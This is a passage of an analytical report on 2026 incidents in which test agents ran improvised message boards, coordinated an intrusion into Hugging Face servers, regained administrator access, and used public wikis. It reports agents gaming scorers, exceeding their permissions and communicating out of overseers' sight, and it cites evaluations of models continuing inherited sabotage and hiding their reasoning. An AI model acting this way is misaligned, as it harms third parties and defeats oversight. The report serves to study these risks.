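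Accounts of how the first board ended differ. Fortune (2026), reporting on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, wrote that the company discovered the messages and shut the operation down in early July. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the server failed under heavy agent traffic on 4 July, and staff took it offline after finding that agents had gained control of it. The leaders responsible for the response did not yet know about the board or see why it mattered. If the later account is right, OpenAI removed the board without intending to stop the agents from communicating.

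Tests resumed on 7 July. By the following afternoon, some agents were exchanging messages on the new server by a different method. About five hours later, another agent, unaware of the first board, started a second, which became the main one. The agent had decided that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on that board.

The habit returned after the old messages were wiped, so if the wipe was complete, those messages can't have carried it. The model is a more likely carrier. OpenAI reports that the agents that started the new board ran on a model trained while the old board existed. Training had rewarded agents for using improvised channels, and OpenAI thinks this probably made the idea of starting a board more obvious to them. This would be an example of a habit that starts in shared text and ends up in a model's weights.

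The evidence is mixed. In one of the model's training runs, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, and only the more serious kind rose sharply. OpenAI believes the habit first arose because it had trained agents to work together through an official tool. The agent that wrote the first request in May had no earlier board to learn from, so the agents in July may not have needed one either.

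### What the founder handed on

About ten hours after the main board began, a new agent arrived with a much larger budget and the same task as the board's founder, and asked for the founder's notes. The founder reasoned that the newcomer could take over the research, and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. In its reasoning, the newcomer described the founder as its predecessor. It also skipped an inspection the founder had already done.

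The newcomer soon became the board's main coordinator. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents they picked at random, nine had at some point received work that could be traced to the newcomer.

This resembles a change of leadership in a human organization, except that the founder was still running hours later. The two agents had the same task, so the successor would have aimed for a passing score without being told to. It inherited information, a list of projects and an account of the main obstacle.

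That account was wrong. The agents had quickly worked out how to produce the required answers, and Wijk and colleagues understand that submitting them would have earned full marks. But the agents had read the paper on the test, ExploitGym, and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but the founder repeated the belief in its handover message, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around the supposed check.

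Levitt and March would probably have called this superstitious learning. Newcomers could also get the belief from reading the paper themselves. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so the agents had no easy way to find out that they were wrong and tell the others.

### Rules and habits on the board

The agents developed rules for sharing files and equipment. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to wait, VETO to block a plan or STOP to end one. Many projects also had an "owner". Agents varied in how closely they followed these rules. One noticed that many others were ignoring a hold but decided to respect it anyway. Another announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, and went ahead when nobody answered.

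In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a copy, but the team allowed only one agent to write to that location. The teammate recalled that another agent had announced a countdown in an earlier emergency, so it did the same and restored the file when no one vetoed it. The owner thanked it on returning. This was more than a shared habit, because the teammate was acting on what it thought the others would accept.

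Words such as "hold", "veto" and "owner" are common in human teams, so an agent could use them without having seen them on a message board. Their appearance is therefore weak evidence that agents copied them from one another. Mailboxes are better evidence, because Wijk and colleagues traced how they spread. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox, which nobody ever used. About five hours later, a second agent, apparently unaware of the first, created its own because the main list of messages had become too long. About eight hours after that, a third agent made one. Within minutes, a fourth looked at the third agent's mailbox, described it in its reasoning as a new convention, and made another.

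Agents invented the mailbox independently at least twice before the first clear case of copying. Someone who saw only the finished mailboxes could not have told the copy from the inventions.

A later habit, signing messages, seems to have reached agents that had no part in starting it. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began adding cryptographic signatures to prove who had written a message. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures, and they had signed 429 messages. Wijk and colleagues found that a later set of agents rediscovered the board and took up signing from the first set. They did not look into this further because it happened after the period they were investigating.

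### The turn to Hugging Face

Agents on the board hoped that data held by Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked. Early on 11 July, one announced that it had found a way to extract information from the company's servers. Hundreds of others left their projects within hours. Wijk and colleagues identified 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours before it began. Over 90% joined, though some took part only briefly. Agents that discovered the board during the attack joined very quickly too.

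Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons, and the researchers did not check the classifications in detail.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or equipment that agents could share | 66 |
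| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software that the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all of these agents saw the attack as a possible way to pass their tests. They had that aim before they heard about Hugging Face, and they learned a new way to pursue it from the board.

### Same model, same task, same rewards

One agent recognized that the attack went beyond its task, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The impossibility of the task would also have been a reason for an agent working alone, but the example of its peers depended on the board. It is hard to tell how much each reason contributed.

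A common cause could explain much of the agents' similar behavior. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. Training had also sometimes rewarded the model for reaching answers in ways OpenAI did not intend. Agents with this shared training and the same kind of unsolvable task could all start looking for a way to cheat without inheriting the idea from other agents.

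The tasks that brought agents to the board support this explanation. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. A task from this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

Agents that had more time to work were also more likely to take part. Even the interest in Hugging Face had appeared before, in May, when an agent in a training run searched the Hugging Face website for a missing file because it suspected that its exercise came from there.

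But a common cause doesn't explain the timing. Hundreds of agents with different tasks turned to Hugging Face after the same announcement and divided the work among themselves. If each agent had thought of Hugging Face by itself, we would expect them to start at different times and often repeat one another's work. Agents that shared a cause but didn't communicate would look more like those in Carlini's compiler project, which all fixed the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes.

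Some agents also made sacrifices that are hard to explain by a wish to pass their own tests. Some of the group's experiments could end the run of the agent that carried them out. Coordinators appointed recruiters, who looked for volunteers with little budget left. One agent promised to take part, tried to put it off for two hours, and apparently went ahead after another agent told it that the result would "save hundreds".

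Many of these agents had less to lose than it seems, because they believed they had already disqualified themselves. One that still had a very large budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Their willingness to help could also have come from training in collaboration, which one researcher suggested to Wijk and colleagues might explain why agents treated each other's requests as instructions. Even so, each agent learned from the board which experiment to risk its run for.

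One of these experiments also continued after the agent that proposed it had withdrawn. On 9 July, an agent suggested that others arrange for details of the scoring process to reach the board after they submitted their answers. A few short-lived agents tried it. The agent that proposed this prepared its own attempt but cancelled minutes before submitting because it thought the risk to its task was too high. The project then stalled until the coordinator revived it and assigned it to a series of new owners. Early on 11 July, after many failed attempts, an agent sent back part of the information with help from several others.

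This is good evidence that the board could keep a joint project going as the agents working on it changed. It is less clear how much the board affected what the agents did. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, but the main set of transcripts contained only agents that had used the board, and neither report compares them with agents that had equally hard tasks and never found it.

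### After the coordinators stopped

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment. The eleven agents that the analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators had all stopped by early that day. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down, but they don't know why. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, which they attribute to the loss of so many agents and the lack of results that would help any agent pass.

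The founder's successor had already assigned agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the software in its own task. They found none, and the successor seemed to lose interest, though its transcript ended soon afterwards. When Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, one decided to wait for the service to recover and another posted on the message board that this line of work was over. Agents working under a new coordinator also returned that year to an earlier project, which involved OpenAI's own server.

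The decline is some evidence against the idea that the board had created a lasting aim to attack Hugging Face, but fewer agents would write fewer messages even if each were as committed as before. The attack also outlasted its coordinators, since OpenAI's timeline records further intrusions for about another day.

On 19 July, agents in a separate test, running on a different internal model, found material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator access. The stored material had therefore passed a capability from one model to another. However, these agents had their own test to pass, so they had a reason to use the material without adopting anyone else's aim.

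### Boards on public wikis

On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that agents had also been using DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the incident the next day and admitted that it had not disclosed what happened. The agents were working on a web research test, according to Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026).

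Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-chosen names over six weeks, or about five messages per name. One agent could have used several names, but the board probably kept going while most of its users came and went. That board is therefore a harder test of persistence than the July board, where many of the same users stayed for days.

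The agents on the wiki shared test answers, so each newcomer had an immediate reason to read what others had left. Some also wrote about preserving information in case agents were terminated. When the wiki's administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup page with a name starting with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer. These details come from eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*.

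Agents on OpenAI's internal server had begun their messages with "zz" for a different reason. Their message list ran in reverse alphabetical order, so the prefix put messages at the top. Similar models may have solved two sorting problems in a similar way, which is a simpler explanation than one group copying the other, though the names alone could suggest copying.

Reports of other boards soon followed. Fortune (2026) describes nearly 30 edits that agents made to a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki from May to July, and text-sharing sites where agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), the researchers had added ten more websites to their report by 10 September, but nobody had traced most of the new sites to a company. The same agents may have used more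 than one of these sites. Still, because boards kept appearing in new places, the habit of posting more likely came from the models and their tasks than from the text on any one board.

### Did the agents share an aim?

The July group passes the blocked-route test if its aim was to get a passing score on tasks it could not solve as intended. It pursued several approaches at once, took up the attack on Hugging Face when that looked promising, and turned to other work when the attack produced nothing useful. The group does much worse on the test if its aim was to attack Hugging Face, because few agents seem to have looked for a way back in after the company shut them out.

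The teammate that restored the shared file, the agents that introduced signatures and the one that backed up the wiki page all protected the group's ability to work together. Each could have done so because the group was useful for its own task, so these actions don't show that keeping the group going had become an end in itself.

The agents also applied the board's rules to new cases. One that had obtained access to an unrelated cloud service noted that no HOLD covered it and took this as permission to look around. Another asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset. A third agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the second agent complied. The board could therefore spread restraint as well as misconduct, although Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did.

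None of this shows that the agents inherited their main aim. Most of them overlapped with earlier members, and each arrived with a test that gave it a reason to want a passing score. The aim was not fully emergent either, because OpenAI had chosen to score the tests. Like Merton's officials, the agents pursued the measure instead of the purpose behind it.

Helping what the agents called the "collective" is a better candidate for an emergent aim, because nobody had asked these agents to help one another. The most informative cases would be agents whose tasks some model had already solved, since they had less reason of their own to look for a way around the scorer. If they joined that project and kept working on it after its leaders had gone, the aim would be more likely to have come from the board. Neither report gives separate results for these agents.

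## How can the source of a persistent aim be identified?

Suppose a company's agents keep restarting a service for months, though nobody asked them to protect it. Earlier agents may have left notes telling them to. The model may have learned the habit in training, or the agents may score higher on their task when the service is up. An engineer may keep mentioning the service in prompts. The logs could look the same in all these cases. The message boards of July 2026 raise the same problem, because the agents on them had the same model and similar tasks as well as shared messages.

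### Blaming the wrong source

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) use the term "Misattribution Gap" for the mistake of blaming a model for behaviour that comes from its memory. In their opening example, an imaginary company finds customers' identification numbers in reports to its board. The company retrains the model, and the problem stops but returns one reporting cycle later. The cause is a document in the agents' shared memory that looks like an official compliance policy.

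Ahad and colleagues state a theorem that for any series of logs from an agent with a bad entry in its memory, a misaligned agent with a clean memory could have produced identical logs. An investigator who has only the logs therefore can't tell which kind of agent produced them. Ahad and colleagues also conclude that testing the model or examining its internal activity can't separate the two, but this doesn't follow, because two agents with identical logs may behave differently once somebody empties their memories.

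They also tried an existing automatic method for finding the cause of a failure on 64 cases in which an entry they had planted caused the harm. The method attributed every failure to the model. In 59 of 65 valid test cases, however, the agents' written reasoning cited the planted document as their authority, so an investigator could have found it by looking up the citation. A citation is still only a lead, since an agent could cite a policy to justify something it would have done anyway.

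### Changing one source at a time

A more reliable method is to run copies of the project in the four combinations of records and model described earlier, with the same tools and prompts, and measure how often the behaviour occurs in each. The experimenter would replace the old records with records from a similar project whose agents never had the habit, because simply wiping the old ones would also remove facts that the agents need. The replacements should be about as long and as useful as the originals.

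The experimenter would then repeat all four combinations with a different task, whose success does not depend on whether the service is running. The table gives invented figures for the share of runs in which agents act to keep the service up.

| Records | Model | Original task | Changed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 60% | 54% |
| Old | New | 50% | 45% |
| Fresh | Old | 10% | 3% |
| Fresh | New | 8% | 1% |

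On the original task, the old records add 50 percentage points with the old model (60 − 10) and 42 with the new one (50 − 8), so their main effect is the average, 46 points. The old model adds 10 points with the old records and 2 with the fresh ones, so its main effect is 6 points. In this example, the behaviour comes mostly from the records.

The interaction measures how much the effect of one source depends on the other:

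$$(60-10)-(50-8)=8$$

In absolute terms, the old records raise the rate slightly more with the old model than with the new one, perhaps because the old model follows their wording more literally. But in relative terms there is hardly any interaction between records and model, since the old records multiply the rate by 6 with the old model and by 6.25 with the new one.

When an interaction is large, the main effects can mislead. If the rate with the old records and the new model were 12% instead of 50%, the records would add 50 points with the old model and only 4 with the new one. Their main effect would be the average, 27 points, which matches neither. The behaviour would depend on the old model reading the old records.

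Small effects take many runs to detect. With 100 independent runs for each combination, the margin of error is about 8 points for each main effect and 16 for the interaction. The effect of the records would be clear, but the experimenter couldn't be confident that the model had any effect. The experimenter would need about 800 runs per combination to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point interaction.

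In the last column, the rate with fresh records and a new model falls from 8% to 1%, so most of what remained after both swaps came from the original task. The old records still add about 48 points. If the rate with the old records had also fallen to a few percent, it would be more likely that the records only helped agents do something their task already gave them reason to do.

To test whether a person was the source, the experimenter could replay the engineer's prompts with every mention of the service removed.

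Das and colleagues ran part of this design. They compared misaligned notes with ordinary ones and changed the successor's model. But they had planted the goal themselves, so they already knew its source.

### Testing for a collective aim

One agent can restart a service with a single command, so the rates in the table can't show a collective aim. A test for a collective aim might give one agent permission to read the error logs, another to change the settings and a third to restart the service.

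The experimenter would replace all three agents at once, repeating this for perhaps 20 generations and passing on only the records. Then they would disable the usual restart command, leaving another way to restart that no record mentions and that requires all three agents. If groups with the old records found this method much more often than groups with fresh records, they would probably have inherited an aim as well as a procedure. Agents with the old records but no way to communicate would be a useful comparison, because their attempts should be less coordinated.

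The experimenter would need to run this test with both models and count lines of descent instead of agents. One warning in the shared store can change what every later agent does, so 60 agents in a single line are much closer to one observation than to 60. MacNeil and Sherif had the same problem, with two groups per condition. If each of the eight combinations had 20 lines of descent, and each line had 20 generations of three agents, the experiment would take 9,600 sessions, about five times as many as Carlini's compiler project.

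### What gets in the way

In a real project, the records that may carry the aim also hold facts the agents need. Agents with fresh records might stop restarting the service only because they no longer know its address. The experimenter can check for this by measuring how well these agents do their ordinary work. The experimenter could instead delete only the lines about the service, but this requires knowing which lines matter.

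Several copies of the same instruction can hide one another's influence. Suppose three files contain it, an agent reads each with a probability of 70%, and reading one is enough. The chance that the agent sees the instruction is

$$1-0.3^3=97.3\%$$

Deleting one of the three files lowers the chance that the aim persists only to 91%, so an investigator who removed and restored the files one at a time would conclude that each hardly mattered. Deleting all three would lower the chance to zero. Investigators therefore need to remove entries in groups, but the number of possible groups grows quickly, exceeding a million for 20 suspect entries.

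Swaps also reveal only what sustains a behaviour now. Finding out how it began would mean rerunning months of work, but the company may have retired the old model, and the websites and customers the agents dealt with have changed. A team that clears out old notes may also destroy evidence of the behaviour's origin. Dated copies of the records, prompts and model would preserve some of that evidence.

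Even a developer with access to its own training records can fail to find a source. After a cybersecurity incident involving Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic searched the model's training for the cause of its biased reasoning but could not identify a single root cause. The company found that such reasoning had become less common across its production models. It hypothesizes that newer training environments are responsible, and has some evidence for this.

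### Will a model continue what it inherits?

A more limited test is whether a model continues misconduct already under way. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether a model flags misaligned actions that appear to be its own, using 500 synthetic transcripts that each place the model partway through a series of such actions. An aligned model should stop and correct course, whatever its history contains.

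The paper also argues that this test would be hard for a misaligned model to cheat. To pass every time, the model would have to distinguish planted histories from real ones, expose the misconduct in the planted ones, and never accidentally expose its own.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports results from a similar test of four Claude models acting as research agents inside AI companies. The full set has 297 scenarios. In one part, the agents started from scratch. In another, they inherited a history in which a different model had begun to sabotage the research, and the institute checked whether they corrected the problem or continued it.

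| Model | Started sabotage unprompted | Actively continued inherited sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |

These figures resemble part of the swap experiment. The inherited history made a difference for three models and none for the fourth, which suggests that its effect depends on the model. The comparison is only approximate because the two parts of the evaluation may not have used matching scenarios.

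Mythos Preview also tended to hide what it was doing. When it continued sabotage and its history included reasoning about sabotage, its own reasoning differed from what it presented to users 65% of the time. The figure was 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and UK AISI doesn't know why the rates differ.

All four models could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked. This weakens the argument that such tests are hard to cheat, though a model that can tell them apart when asked may not do so on its own. UK AISI also cautions that models may never encounter such histories in practice, and that the link between continuing sabotage and starting it is unclear. Without a blocked-route test, the results can't show whether a model has adopted the aim behind the sabotage.

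### What developers report about spread

In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic sees little risk that misalignment arising in one instance could spread to others, mainly because instances inside the company communicate through text that people or software monitor, and because recent models struggle to write complex codes. Anthropic expects somebody would probably notice if a large piece of unusual information reached hundreds of instances over a few days. It accepts that monitoring is weaker on the open internet, but notes that the model was not widely deployed.

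Anthropic's argument is strongest for long plans and strange messages. It is weaker for a short note that looks like ordinary office policy, which lasted through 100 unrelated sessions in some of Das and colleagues' tests. The OpenAI message boards also show the risk of relying on readable text, since agents exchanged plain messages there for about seven weeks before OpenAI took the first server offline. However, those agents were in training or taking tests, while Anthropic's argument is about models working inside the company.

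In 2026, Redwood Research compared this report with documents from four other developers. Redwood found no substantive analysis of loss-of-control risk in Google DeepMind's document for Gemini 3.1, xAI's for Grok 4.1 or OpenAI's for GPT-5.5, although OpenAI included more relevant evidence. Meta's report on Muse Spark assessed that risk overall but did not mention spread during deployment.

Redwood Research largely agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos Preview, but noted that Anthropic never returned to the subject in the later sections on overall risk. It recommended that Anthropic add spread between instances to its list of risk pathways, the ways a model could do serious harm. It also wanted Anthropic to consider in the overall assessment whether a model's motivations stay stable during use.

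Another Anthropic risk report, published in August, defines misalignment as a property of a specific computation that a model performs "in a given context", according to the newsletter commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). Under this definition, the same model can be misaligned when given one set of records but not when given another. Anthropic judges the expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment to be low, but it is less confident in this judgment than in ruling out misalignment across a broad range of situations. It raised its overall risk rating from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents.

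The list of risk pathways grew from six in April to eight in August. The additions concern interference with other AI developers and with governments, and none of the eight specifically covers spread between instances. thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour, because its agents had unintended internet access 141,006 times in an evaluation before a retrospective review found the problem.

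Anthropic thought misalignment might spread through shared code, among other channels. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Claude now writes a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases. In April, Anthropic wrote that people reviewed code before it entered the shared codebases, but thezvi infers from the August report that people no longer do most of these reviews.
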